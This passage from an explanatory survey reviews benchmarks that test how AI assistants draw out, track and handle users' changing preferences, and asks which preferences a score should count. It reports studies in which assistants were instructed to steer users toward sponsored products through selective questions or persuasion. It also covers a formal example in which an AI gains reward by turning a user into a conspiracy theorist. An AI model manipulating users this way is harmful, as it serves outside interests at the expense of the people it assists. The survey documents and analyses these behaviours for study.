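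Their comments fit the idea behind the training. Users of the untrained model complained that it repeated things and made only minor changes, while some users of the trained one felt it had "anticipated what I was thinking". It may have found a preference they already had, or they may have liked its suggestion and adopted it. Others found the options overwhelming, and one complained that the model had removed an idea they had only asked it to adjust.

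### Questions, examples and explanations

In DiscoverLLM, a well-chosen question can make the user aware of any requirement. Saracay and colleagues assume that some preferences need more than a question. Their model of users, CoPref, borrows a distinction that economists developed in the 1970s to describe what buyers need to know before they can judge a product:

| Type of feature | Example | What lets the user form a preference |
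|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | A style the user recognises on sight | Examples of real products |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | A technical explanation |

Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can state a budget when asked. They may have no opinion on how deep the lugs (the raised parts of the sole) should be, because they don't know that lug depth affects which ground they can walk on safely. Asking them about it won't help until the assistant has explained this.

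The simulated user has a target product $x^*$, and its *preference state* $S_t$ is the set of features on which it has formed a preference by turn $t$. In symbols, Saracay and colleagues' update rule is

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{f \in \mathcal{F}(x^*) : \text{the agent's message unlocks } f\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}(x^*)$ is the set of features that apply to the target. A message unlocks a feature if it refers to it in a way that suits its type. If an agent asks about a search feature and an experience feature in the same message, only the search feature joins the set. The user's preference on each unlocked feature is whatever the target has, so if the target costs $47, the user wants to pay $50 or less.

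CoPref treats genre as a search feature for all its film users. This fits the survey by Xia and colleagues, which found a preference for early questions about features. However, CoPref's film users need examples to decide whether they want a slow-burning plot.

Saracay and colleagues based the model partly on their sweater study, in which 56% of the 25 participants asked for only examples or only explanations, and the rest asked for both. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that had the same type for every participant, so CoPref lets a feature's type differ between users.

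Participants always got the kind of help they had asked for, so the study doesn't show that the kind of help has to match the feature. An explanation might have worked just as well for those who wanted examples. The researchers also counted any written preference as a success, without checking whether the person still held it later. They recruited participants by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30.

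### CoShop and its team score

CoShop tests agents with CoPref users who want films, books or clothes from the retailer H&M. Each category has 100 users, who each represent a real person in an existing dataset, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A clothes shopper starts with preferences on about four features and could form preferences on about 37. For films, the figures are about two and 88.

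The agent talks to the user for up to five turns. During this stage it can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten products. It then searches more thoroughly on its own and writes a report recommending five products, from which the user picks one. The main score, *team accuracy*, is the share of users who pick the target:

$$\text{team accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_i = x_i^*]$$

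Here $N$ is the number of users, $\hat{x}_i$ is the product that user $i$ picks, and the bracket is 1 if that product is the target and 0 otherwise. The user judges the five products only on the features in its final preference state, so an agent can find the right sweater and still fail if the user can't tell it from the other four.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the preferences at the start, it chose the target 94.3% of the time on average. With CoPref users, team accuracy was 27.6%. This drop somewhat exaggerates the problem, since no real person would begin by listing 88 preferences about a film. GPT-5.2 provides a more informative comparison. Under the same conversation limits, it scored 57.0% with users who could form any preference in response to a question and 27.7% with CoPref users.

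| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Preferences formed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |

No model exceeded 56% in any category. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the highest average, apparently because its conversations lasted longer. It typically used all five turns and showed more products than the other models. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and did more of the work itself. A fifth of its questions only asked users to confirm something they had already said.

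Although the agents' instructions summarized the three types of feature, none of the models volunteered technical explanations, so no user formed a preference on a credence feature. The models showed examples but tended to describe them by the features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete lists of features, the share of preferences formed rose from 44% to 61%, and team accuracy from 36% to 46%.

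The simulated user learns from such a list more easily than a person would. It forms a preference the first time an agent mentions a feature in the right way, even if the same message mentions dozens of others, whereas a real shopper would probably stop reading. If developers trained a model on CoShop's score without limiting message length, it might learn to send long lists of features.

CoShop also assigns features to types crudely, based on each person's past purchases. If someone buys items with a feature much more often than their share of the catalogue would suggest, the feature counts as search. If they buy them about as often, it counts as experience, and if they rarely buy them or the feature is rare in the catalogue, it counts as credence. As a result, none of the clothes shoppers can say whether they want vegan clothing without a technical explanation, or whether they want a waterproof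 jacket without seeing examples. A book's author is a credence feature for every reader, although readers can easily ask for another book by an author they like.

The scoring also has some measurement error, because a language model identifies which features each of the agent's messages mentions. It was correct for 94% of products but only 74% of questions, so an agent is more likely to get credit for showing an example than for asking a question.

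These results may understate what current models can do, since the newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The web page for the CoShop software, also by Saracay and colleagues, gives instructions for testing other models but lists no scores for them. By default, the software simulates the user with a different model than the one used in the paper, so new scores might not be directly comparable with the paper's.

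### Preferences that a mention can trigger

*AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark, gives some indirect evidence that the difficulty isn't specific to CoShop. It mixes several kinds of preference in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. Some are ordinary missing details, which the simulated user reveals when asked. Others are *triggered preferences*, which the user forms only after the agent mentions a feature. For example, a shopper may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates until the agent shows them running shoes that have them.

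In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 on the ordinary missing details, where 1 means the purchase satisfied them all, and 0.23 on triggered preferences. GPT-5.1 scored 0.79 and 0.18. Telling the models to consider before each step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences raised GPT-5.1's score on triggered preferences to 0.30 but made no difference to Claude's. The 100 shopping tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences, so these scores are imprecise. The travel tasks contain about 175, on which Claude scored 0.65, slightly better than on preferences that turned out to be impossible to meet.

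Some triggered preferences are odd. In one task, the user wants protein powder in a pack of 19 servings but says so only if the agent mentions that size. The task was built from a product with 19 servings, whose details became the user's preferences. A real person who had never thought about pack sizes might just as easily have chosen 30 servings.

### What is still fixed

Compared with benchmarks whose simulated users can answer everything, these reward an assistant for more than asking questions. DiscoverLLM gives credit for a draft that helps the user see what they want, and CoShop also tests whether the user has learned enough to recognise a good recommendation. But both benchmarks fix in advance what the user will end up wanting.

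Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they "model discovery rather than construction". Suppose a user has so far worked out only that they want a poem about a pet, and the assistant writes one about a parrot. A real person might love it and stop there. But the simulated user's tree specifies a cat, so the parrot is a near miss that only brings the user closer to wanting a cat. If the final poem is about the parrot, it fails the check for a cat, however good it is.

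Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, but those preferences always match the target. For many of CoShop's clothes shoppers, the neckline is an experience feature. If the agent shows such a shopper only V-neck sweaters and the target has a round neck, the shopper still ends up wanting a round neck. The examples determine when the preference appears but not what it is. A real shopper might have liked one of the V-necks, and seeing expensive sweaters first might have raised their budget.

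A real person chose each of CoShop's targets, which is an advantage over an invented profile. But that person chose from what they happened to come across, and another shop or assistant might have led them to something else. They might also have been just as happy with a different sweater. Someone who has given five stars to many films still has only one right answer in CoShop, so if the agent recommends another of their favourites and the simulated user picks it, the benchmark records a failure.

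*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's question change the user's goal, but the new goal comes from a set of alternatives prepared in advance.

In DiscoverLLM and CoShop, users also never drop a preference once it enters $I_t$ or $S_t$. A user can't ask for a cat in a poem, read the draft and decide against the cat. DiscoverLLM and CoShop both acknowledge this simplification and say that it makes the task easier for the assistant. Preferences never change, so the assistant also risks nothing by getting the user to commit early. DiscoverLLM's reward gives a full point for each new requirement, even one that a real writer would drop two drafts later.

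Kim and colleagues checked the assumption against their 75 conversations with people and found a real reversal in only four, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. The true number may be higher, because the researchers read only the conversations that a language model had picked out as seeming to contain a reversal. They also counted it as browsing rather than a reversal when someone chose one of the assistant's suggested directions and then said "No, explore the second direction". The tasks took about 15 minutes on average, and a person planning a kitchen over several weeks has far more time to change their mind.

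## Benchmarks with users who change their minds

Unlike DiscoverLLM and CoShop, some benchmarks from 2026 let users replace or drop earlier requests, so the assistant also has to work out which parts of the conversation no longer apply.

### Revealing, revising and switching

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three things a user can do in a later message. Suppose someone has asked for a good restaurant in New York. If they add that they are vegan, they *reveal* a detail that was true all along. If they then ask for somewhere in Brooklyn, they *revise* a detail, and the assistant has to replace the old location. If they ask the assistant to book a table, they *switch* to a new task, and some of the earlier details still apply.

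Writing conversations in which users change their minds takes a lot of work by hand, because each change requires a new correct answer. Tack and colleagues instead take an existing problem with a known answer and build the conversation backwards from it. Suppose the original task is to book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. A language model generates a wrong value for one detail, such as New York for the location, which the user gives early on and later corrects. It also generates an earlier task that leads to the original one, such as finding a restaurant. By the last message, the user's request matches the original task, so the benchmark can use the original answer key to score the assistant's final response. Earlier responses aren't scored.

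Tack and colleagues tested nine models on conversations with two reveals, two revisions and two switches. For four of the models, the table compares accuracy on the original problem, given in a single message, with accuracy at the end of the conversation.

| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search questions | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
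| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |

Three of the other models fixed no bugs in the long conversations. At least one of them, GPT 5.1, kept running out of its 100 tool calls per message, so its score of zero is weak evidence about whether it had followed the user's changes.

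On the arithmetic problems, revisions lowered scores the least and switches the most. GPT 5.5 still solved 97% after two revisions and 96% after two reveals, but only 87.5% after two switches. The extra messages don't explain the drop. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-message conversations with one change of each type, and 87.5% when three repeated messages were added. When three further changes replaced the repeats, it scored 82.0%. On the search questions, reveals lowered scores more than switches did. GPT 5.5 fell from 65% to 46% with reveals alone, but only to 62% with switches alone.

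The small effect of revisions may come from how the users word them. They introduce a revision with phrases like "Wait, I need to correct that", and one user explains that they had swapped two numbers in a geometry problem. This is closer to correcting a slip than to changing one's mind, and the users tell the assistant exactly what to replace. The assistant's questions also can't change what the user wants, because the script fixes every change in advance.

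Models do much worse when users revise their requests many times. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, also start from tasks with known answers, but their users can replace the same requirement several times and withdraw others. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating what they now want. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it got the final request directly, 34% at the easiest level of changes and 18% at the hardest. All eight models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points at the hardest level. To check the effect of length, the researchers wrote conversations of the same length in which the user changed nothing. Models averaged 0.73 out of 1 on these, close to the 0.78 for a single message, but only 0.47 on the matching conversations with changes.

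### Changes that the user never mentions

The users in both of those benchmarks announce their changes. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), users mention only an event in their lives, and the assistant has to infer how it affects their preferences. One user likes to discuss questions in a Socratic style, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks without saying so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the correct response is the direct one.

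The benchmark has 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations, and 4,245 multiple-choice questions. The model reads the history and picks one of five responses. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all answered wrongly without the history, which is why a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing. Ten of the 25 models in the main test scored below 20%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

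The changes account for only a small part of this difficulty. On average, the models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they answered a question about a changed preference incorrectly, they picked the outdated response 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models showed both patterns.

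A separate test on 200 questions gives clearer evidence that models fail to infer the change. It included two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

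Removing months of irrelevant conversation didn't help either model, but telling the models about the change did. Three human annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and at least two of them chose the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions.

It is less clear that an assistant should draw such conclusions about a real person. To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, and only 17.5% of 470 events met that threshold. An assistant that assumed a large change after every event would usually be wrong. An assistant could instead ask the new chief executive whether she still wants to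 talk things through or would rather have a recommendation, but HorizonBench doesn't let the model ask anything.

### The permitted changes in Drift-Bench++

Drift-Bench++, which Zhang, Chao and colleagues published in September 2026, includes unannounced changes and lets the agent ask about them. Unusually, it also lets the agent's own question trigger a change. Its tasks come from WebShop and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

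For each task, the builders prepare a graph of intents the user might have. One WebShop user first wants wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20. The user can then add a requirement (faux fur), drop one (the size), replace one (grey instead of black) or move to a different task. The builders select up to eight alternatives to the original intent and link them so that a user can change their mind more than once. They also run each alternative in the shop or the airline's system to confirm that it has a valid answer. By default, users can't return to an intent they have left, for example by switching from black to grey and back.

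The opening request is also flawed. In one version of the jeans task, the user asks for "options that fit my budget" without stating the $20 limit, which raises the number of acceptable purchases from 14 to 25. The agent therefore has to work out what the user originally wanted and keep up with later changes.

It has to do this before the user's patience runs out:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c(a_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the user's remaining patience at turn $t$ and $c(a_t)$ is how much the agent's action uses. The default user starts with 10 points. A question uses 2, a rejected proposal uses 4, and searching the shop uses none. The agent can therefore ask five questions, or ask three and have one proposal rejected, whereas the value-of-information formula sets no such limit. When the user has too little patience left for another question, the agent has to submit its best answer.

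Each user has one or two opportunities to change their mind, which arise as their patience falls. At each opportunity that arises, there is a 60% chance that the user changes their mind. The user doesn't mention the change, but answers later questions according to the new intent.

The default user has only one opportunity to change their mind. It is available from the start, and any change that is due takes effect before the user judges a proposal. An agent that immediately finds the right black jeans may have them rejected because the user has just switched to grey. Some real customers do this, but probably not 60% of them. The benchmark is a stress test, so its results don't estimate how often agents would fail with ordinary customers.

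### Success with and without questions

The table shows average scores for an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro with the default user. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements. The agent in the last column keeps an editable list of requirements, checks its proposals against the list, and makes notes on which questions worked in earlier tasks.

| Tasks | Can the user's intent change? | No questions | Questions allowed | Questions, list and notes |
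|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Yes | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | No | 61.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Retail | Yes | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Retail | No | 73.4% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Airline | Yes | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Airline | No | 56.9% | 62.5% | 63.1% |

When the user's intent could change, allowing questions added 2 percentage points on WebShop, 18 on the retail tasks and 9 on the airline tasks. When it couldn't change, the gains were smaller, at 1, 13 and 6 points. An agent that never asks can learn of an unannounced change mainly when the user rejects a proposal, which uses up twice as much patience as a question. The airline figures are the least certain because they come from only 40 graphs and varied by about 4 points between runs.

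The list and notes made little difference when the user's intent stayed the same, but added 3 to 4 points when it could change. One published method of asking questions, which tracks the agent's uncertainty about each part of the request, scored 45.6% on WebShop, below the agent that asked nothing.

Some successes were also partly luck. On the WebShop tasks with hidden requirements, the agent that could ask questions scored 50.6%, but only 19.2 points of that came from cases where it learned every hidden requirement before buying. In the other cases, it bought something suitable without knowing everything the user wanted.

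After users changed their minds, the agent failed in different ways depending on the domain. Zhang, Chao and colleagues checked whether each wrong final answer would have been right under the intent the user had just abandoned. For the agent that could ask questions, this was true of 72% of failures on the retail tasks, 41% on the airline tasks and 8% on WebShop. So when the agent failed in retail, it had usually done what the customer wanted before the change, while on WebShop it had usually met neither request.

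To see whether such problems occur in practice, Zhang, Chao and colleagues analysed ten weeks of sessions with a commercial agent, 16,596 in all. Of the sessions on which two judges agreed exactly, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user had said and what they wanted. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings, though difficult tasks might cause both the mismatches and the low ratings. The judges found examples of all four kinds of change in the graphs. But the 23.7% also includes requests that were unclear from the start, so it isn't the share of users who changed their minds. The analysis also doesn't show how often an agent's question led users to change their minds.

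### When a question triggers the change

In *AcCoRD*, too, an agent can prompt the user to change their mind by saying that something is unavailable. One simulated shopper wants strawberry protein powder but will accept vanilla if strawberry is unavailable. *AcCoRD* sets this second choice in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the agent suggests.

Drift-Bench++ leaves more to chance. When the agent asks a question, the simulator checks whether it is about the topic of a permitted change. If the graph allows grey jeans instead of black ones, a question about colour qualifies. After a qualifying question, the default user has a 20% chance of changing their mind, and the most suggestible of the five user types has an 80% chance. A question can't make the user move to a different task.

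The agent's question has little influence on what the user wants next. A question about colour allows the user to replace a requirement, but the simulator picks the replacement at random from all those permitted, so the user might keep the colour and change the price limit.

A change of mind triggered by a question also uses up one of the user's existing opportunities to change their mind. The default user has one opportunity, so their intent changes at most once, however many questions the agent asks. Without this rule, each question could give the user another chance to change their mind. An agent that asked five good questions might then score lower than one that asked none, because its user changed their mind more often. Choosing the new intent at random also makes the benchmark fairer, because an agent can't raise its score by steering users towards something it has already found.

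The rule limits the number of changes but doesn't make the average exactly equal. If the agent asks nothing, the default user has a 60% chance of changing their mind. If the agent's first question touches on a permitted change, it has a 20% chance of triggering that change, and if it doesn't, the scheduled 60% chance still applies. The total chance is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, or 68%. This difference is small enough for a reasonably fair comparison, but it could be larger with the most suggestible users.

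The same rule hides one effect of asking. Suppose one assistant asks only for the missing shoe size, while another keeps suggesting colours and styles the customer hadn't considered. Real customers would probably reconsider more often with the second assistant, and some would be glad while others would end up less sure of what they wanted. Drift-Bench++ allows both assistants' users the same maximum number of changes. Its results also can't isolate the effect of changes triggered by questions, because the comparison runs that kept the user's intent fixed turned off the scheduled changes too.

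Drift-Bench++ also differs in timing from a constructed answer, where the reply already contains the new preference. The user first answers according to the old intent, and then the intent changes. If the agent asks which colour the user wants, the user may say "black" and then silently switch to grey. The agent's question triggered the change, but the agent has to ask again to find out about it.

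An agent succeeds if it asks again and buys the grey jeans. If it buys the black ones instead, the benchmark records a failure caused by acting on an outdated intent. Other measures track how many turns a successful agent needed after the last change and how well agents did overall once the correct answer had changed. All of these measures judge the agent against the new intent, and none compares that intent with the old one. A question that helped someone notice they were tired of black therefore gets the same score as one that talked them out of black jeans they would have loved.

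## Whether a fixed answer key can register a constructed answer

In Drift-Bench++, Zhang and colleagues let an agent's question change what the simulated user wants, but only to one of the alternatives they stored in advance. A more lifelike simulator wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from scoring against a key that exists before the conversation. The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

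1. A benchmark scores a result, or a question, by comparing it with an answer key.
2. The builders settle the key before the conversation, and nothing in the conversation changes it.
3. A user forms a constructed answer in response to a question, so the answer didn't exist when the builders settled the key.
4. The key therefore can't record that answer as something this user wants. At best, the builders happened to write down the same thing.
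5. So the score can't credit an assistant for helping the user form the answer.

A constructed answer can still raise the score. If the user picks an exhibition because the assistant mentioned one, and the benchmark's builders had written "modern art" into the key, the plan gets full marks. It would get the same marks if the user had wanted to see modern art all week, because the score measures only how well the plan matches the key.

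Premise 3 doesn't apply to plain facts, such as whether the user has a car. A fixed key is right for these facts, and HiL-Bench favours them by admitting only gaps with a single resolution. If a user claimed to own a car in answer to one question and denied it in answer to another, one of the answers would be false, and a benchmark should count it as an error. The argument applies only to the gaps that remain once the facts are known.

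### Two questions, two Saturdays

Suppose the Saturday user has no car, forty euros and a six o'clock limit, and hasn't thought about how to spend the day. One assistant asks, "Museums or parks?" The user picks museums and settles on plan A, a few hours alone in a museum of modern art. Another assistant asks, "On your own or with someone?" This reminds the user of a friend they haven't seen since spring, and they settle on plan B, a picnic with that friend by the river. The user would be happy with either plan and would stand by whichever one they made.

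As in the first version of this example, the stored description also includes the user's wish to see some modern art. Both plans fit the three facts, but only plan A includes art. Plan B therefore fails a benchmark that requires every detail and scores 0.75 on one that weights the four details equally. If the builders had written "I'd like to see a friend" instead, plan B would pass and plan A would fail, although the user would be the same person.

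The builders could put both plans in the key, but then plan B would also pass when the user had just settled on the museum and wanted to be alone. To prevent that, they would have to make the key depend on which question the assistant asked, so it would no longer be fixed. They would also have to foresee every question that might give the user an idea.

Perhaps the two questions drew on tastes the user had always had, and the user constructed nothing. Kim and colleagues build DiscoverLLM on this assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues interpret their reworded questions similarly. They aimed to change how people express a preference without changing the reward function behind it, meaning the values the preference comes from. If the tastes were there all along, benchmark builders could store them and score plans against them.

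Some tastes seem stable enough for this. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the description still represented their preferences. But a description of the Saturday user's taste that covers both the museum and the picnic would have to be very general, such as "something pleasant that isn't tiring", and hardly any plan would fail it. A description specific enough to rule out bad plans would probably also rule out one of the two good ones.

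### Writing the key afterwards

The obvious remedy is to ask the user what they want after the conversation ends and use the reply as the answer key. Plans A and B would then both pass.

Suppose a third assistant earns a commission from the harbour restaurant and asks, "Would you like a table on the terrace or by the window?" The user hadn't thought of eating out, but they imagine the terrace in the sun and settle on plan C, a lunch that uses up their forty euros. If they then say that this is what they want, plan C passes too, so a key written afterwards can't show whether the assistant helped the user or steered them.

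An answer key written beforehand can sometimes register a constructed answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant helps two simulated users choose between two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is much better on another feature, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both users truthfully answer "comfort", and both get pair B. For the first user, who cares most about comfort, pair B has a utility of 0.80 and pair A 0.53. The second user cares most about the feature the question left out, so pair B has a utility of 0.53 and pair A 0.76. The two conversations are identical, and only the stored preferences show that the second user got the wrong headphones.

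Li then tested this in 40 simulated shopping cases. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question, and in 70% when the questioner was instructed to ask about that product's strength and leave out its rival's. The user was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A language model judged 20 of the recommendations and found all of them consistent with the conversation, including five that left the user clearly worse off. A milder instruction, which mentioned the commercial interest but told the questioner to stay helpful, changed no choices.

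This is a good reason to keep fixed keys for tests of manipulation. But the simulated users had complete preferences from the start, and the question only hid part of them. The person who ends up on the harbour terrace may have had no preference before being asked.

### What satisfaction ratings can't identify

Many studies with real people ask for a satisfaction rating, which is a simple answer key written after the conversation. These ratings can register constructed answers, because a user who enjoys a plan can rate it highly even if nobody predicted it. But a high rating could mean that the assistant reminded the user of an old wish, gave them a new one, talked them into something, or just made them feel heard.

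In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who hadn't. The recommendations they received fitted their preferences better, which gave them some reason to be more satisfied. But they also rated a faulty recommendation as 0.28 points more useful when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about. The mistakes were equally real wherever they occurred, so part of the rating reflected something other than the quality of the advice.

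Asking people to back their choice with money doesn't solve the problem either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among readers who used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote these books.

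Everyone could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, so most people who had kept their book kept it again. A benchmark that scored assistants by whether people stand by their choices would have given the persuasive chatbot and the search engine similar scores.

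Some of these readers may have been glad to hear about a book they would otherwise have missed. Salvi and colleagues point out that if the chatbot had produced only superficial agreement, people should have readily taken the dollar. But the researchers picked the promoted books at random, so the chatbot wasn't choosing them to suit the reader.

### Which preferences should count

If a question can change what the user wants, someone has to decide whether to score the result by the earlier preferences, the later ones or some combination. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this decision formally. In their model, an AI's action can change both the state of the world and the person:

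$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of moving to world state $s_{t+1}$ and personal state $\theta_{t+1}$ if the AI takes action $a_t$ in states $s_t$ and $\theta_t$. The personal state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines the reward function $R_\theta$, which rates what happens. In the value-of-information formula, by contrast, a question changes only the assistant's beliefs about $\theta$.

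Scoring by the preferences at the start or by those at the end gives two different totals:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\text{start}}(x_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t} R_{\text{end}}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, and $R_{\text{start}}$ and $R_{\text{end}}$ are the person's reward functions at the start and end. The first total corresponds roughly to an answer key written before the conversation, and the second to one written afterwards.

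Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger of using later preferences with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but after it changes him, he rates each further showing at +100. An AI that scores its actions by Bob's final preferences therefore gets a higher score by showing him the material, even if it can act only once. If it instead scores each showing by Bob's preferences at the time, one showing scores −100, but three still total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

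Using the initial preferences protects Bob only if he isn't already a conspiracy theorist. If he is, then by this standard the AI should keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Initial preferences can also lead to a result the person regrets. For example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that scores by this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he becomes.

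A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best under all the preferences the person could come to have. The three Saturday plans are a small example. In these invented figures, each column shows how the user would rate the plans after hearing one of the questions:

| Plan | After "Museums or parks?" | After "On your own or with someone?" | After "Terrace or window?" |
|---|---|---|---|
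| A: museum alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: picnic with a friend | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C: harbour restaurant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| No plan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A key written before the conversation uses one column for everyone. A key written afterwards uses whichever column the conversation led to, so each assistant scores 0.9, including the one with the commission.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to use. One is to use the preferences the user would have developed without the AI. This reduces the incentive to steer the user, but plan B would get little credit if the user would never have thought of the friend on their own. Another is to treat one set of preferences as the right one, which requires somebody to decide which set that is.

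A third approach, their own, is to accept an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could reach. Plans A and B pass because they score at least 0.5 in every column, and having no plan scores 0.4. Plan C fails because the user would rate it at 0.2 after either of the other questions. This result is sensible, but the approach is very cautious. If some other question could have convinced the user that a day off should have no plan, both good plans would fail in that column and the assistant could not act.

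All eight have flaws that better data wouldn't remove. Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the person's possible preferences and how they change, and the disagreement remains. They also show that the same ratings can describe different situations. Suppose the AI persuades Bob to take piano lessons, which he resists at first and later loves. The ratings could be exactly those of the conspiracy example, yet many people would welcome the influence. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a judgment about which changes are good for Bob.

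Benchmark builders make the same kind of judgment in choosing when to write the answer key. The timing matters little for a bug report, because the person wants the same method fixed before and after the question. For the Saturday user, whether the picnic counts as a success depends on when the key was written.

### Assigning the questions at random

Researchers can find out whether a question changed what people want without deciding which preferences should count. One way is to assign questions at random and compare what people choose. If 55% of users end up at a museum after the question about museums and 30% do after the question about company, the difference sets a minimum:

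$$\text{share who would have chosen differently} \;\geq\; P(\text{museum} \mid q_1) - P(\text{museum} \mid q_2)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two questions. At least 25% of the users would have made a different choice had they been asked the other question. The true share could be higher, because users whom the questions push in opposite directions cancel out. The comparison doesn't show which users were affected.

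It also needs many people. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points around 50% takes about 390 people per question, which is about as many as took part in the whole study in which GPT-4 questioned people about their preferences.

In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only placed those books first, and 61.2% did when it tried to persuade them. So at least about a third of the readers chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion. This is strong evidence that a conversation can change a choice, because the experiment was large enough and the promoted books were chosen at random. But the chatbot was making a sales pitch, and an ordinary clarifying question may influence choices much less.

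A difference between groups doesn't prove that anyone formed a new preference. When one assistant asks about company, the user may mention a friend they had already arranged to meet, which the other assistant never learns. Researchers can reduce this problem by first recording users' existing commitments and letting everyone choose from the same plans at the end.

Wording can also matter more than subject. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the same people rated the harmfulness of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of comparisons, their two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. A study of clarifying questions should therefore word each question in several ways, to check that the effect comes from its subject.

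Researchers can also ask everyone the same questions and randomise only the order, to test whether the first question has a special influence, as the first price did in the experiments with unpleasant sounds. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. An item's position shifted its rating by at most 1.4 points, and order had no significant effect overall. So question order doesn't always affect people's answers, at least when they are rating general priorities rather than planning something new.

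### Asking again later

A second round of questions, days or weeks later, can show whether an effect lasts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's value priorities shifted after they talked to a language model, although its instructions mentioned no values and left the recommendation to the participant. The shift was strongest right after the conversation and had weakened by the next task. A researcher who asked only at the end of the chat could have mistaken a temporary shift for a lasting one.

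Other changes can still be present after weeks of use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* combined random assignment with a second measurement after 28 days. After adjusting for initial preferences, people assigned personal topics had three times the odds of choosing AI for personal matters as people assigned non-personal topics. But the second measurement came at the end of a month of conversations, so researchers would have to ask again after a break to learn whether the new preference lasts once the conversations stop.

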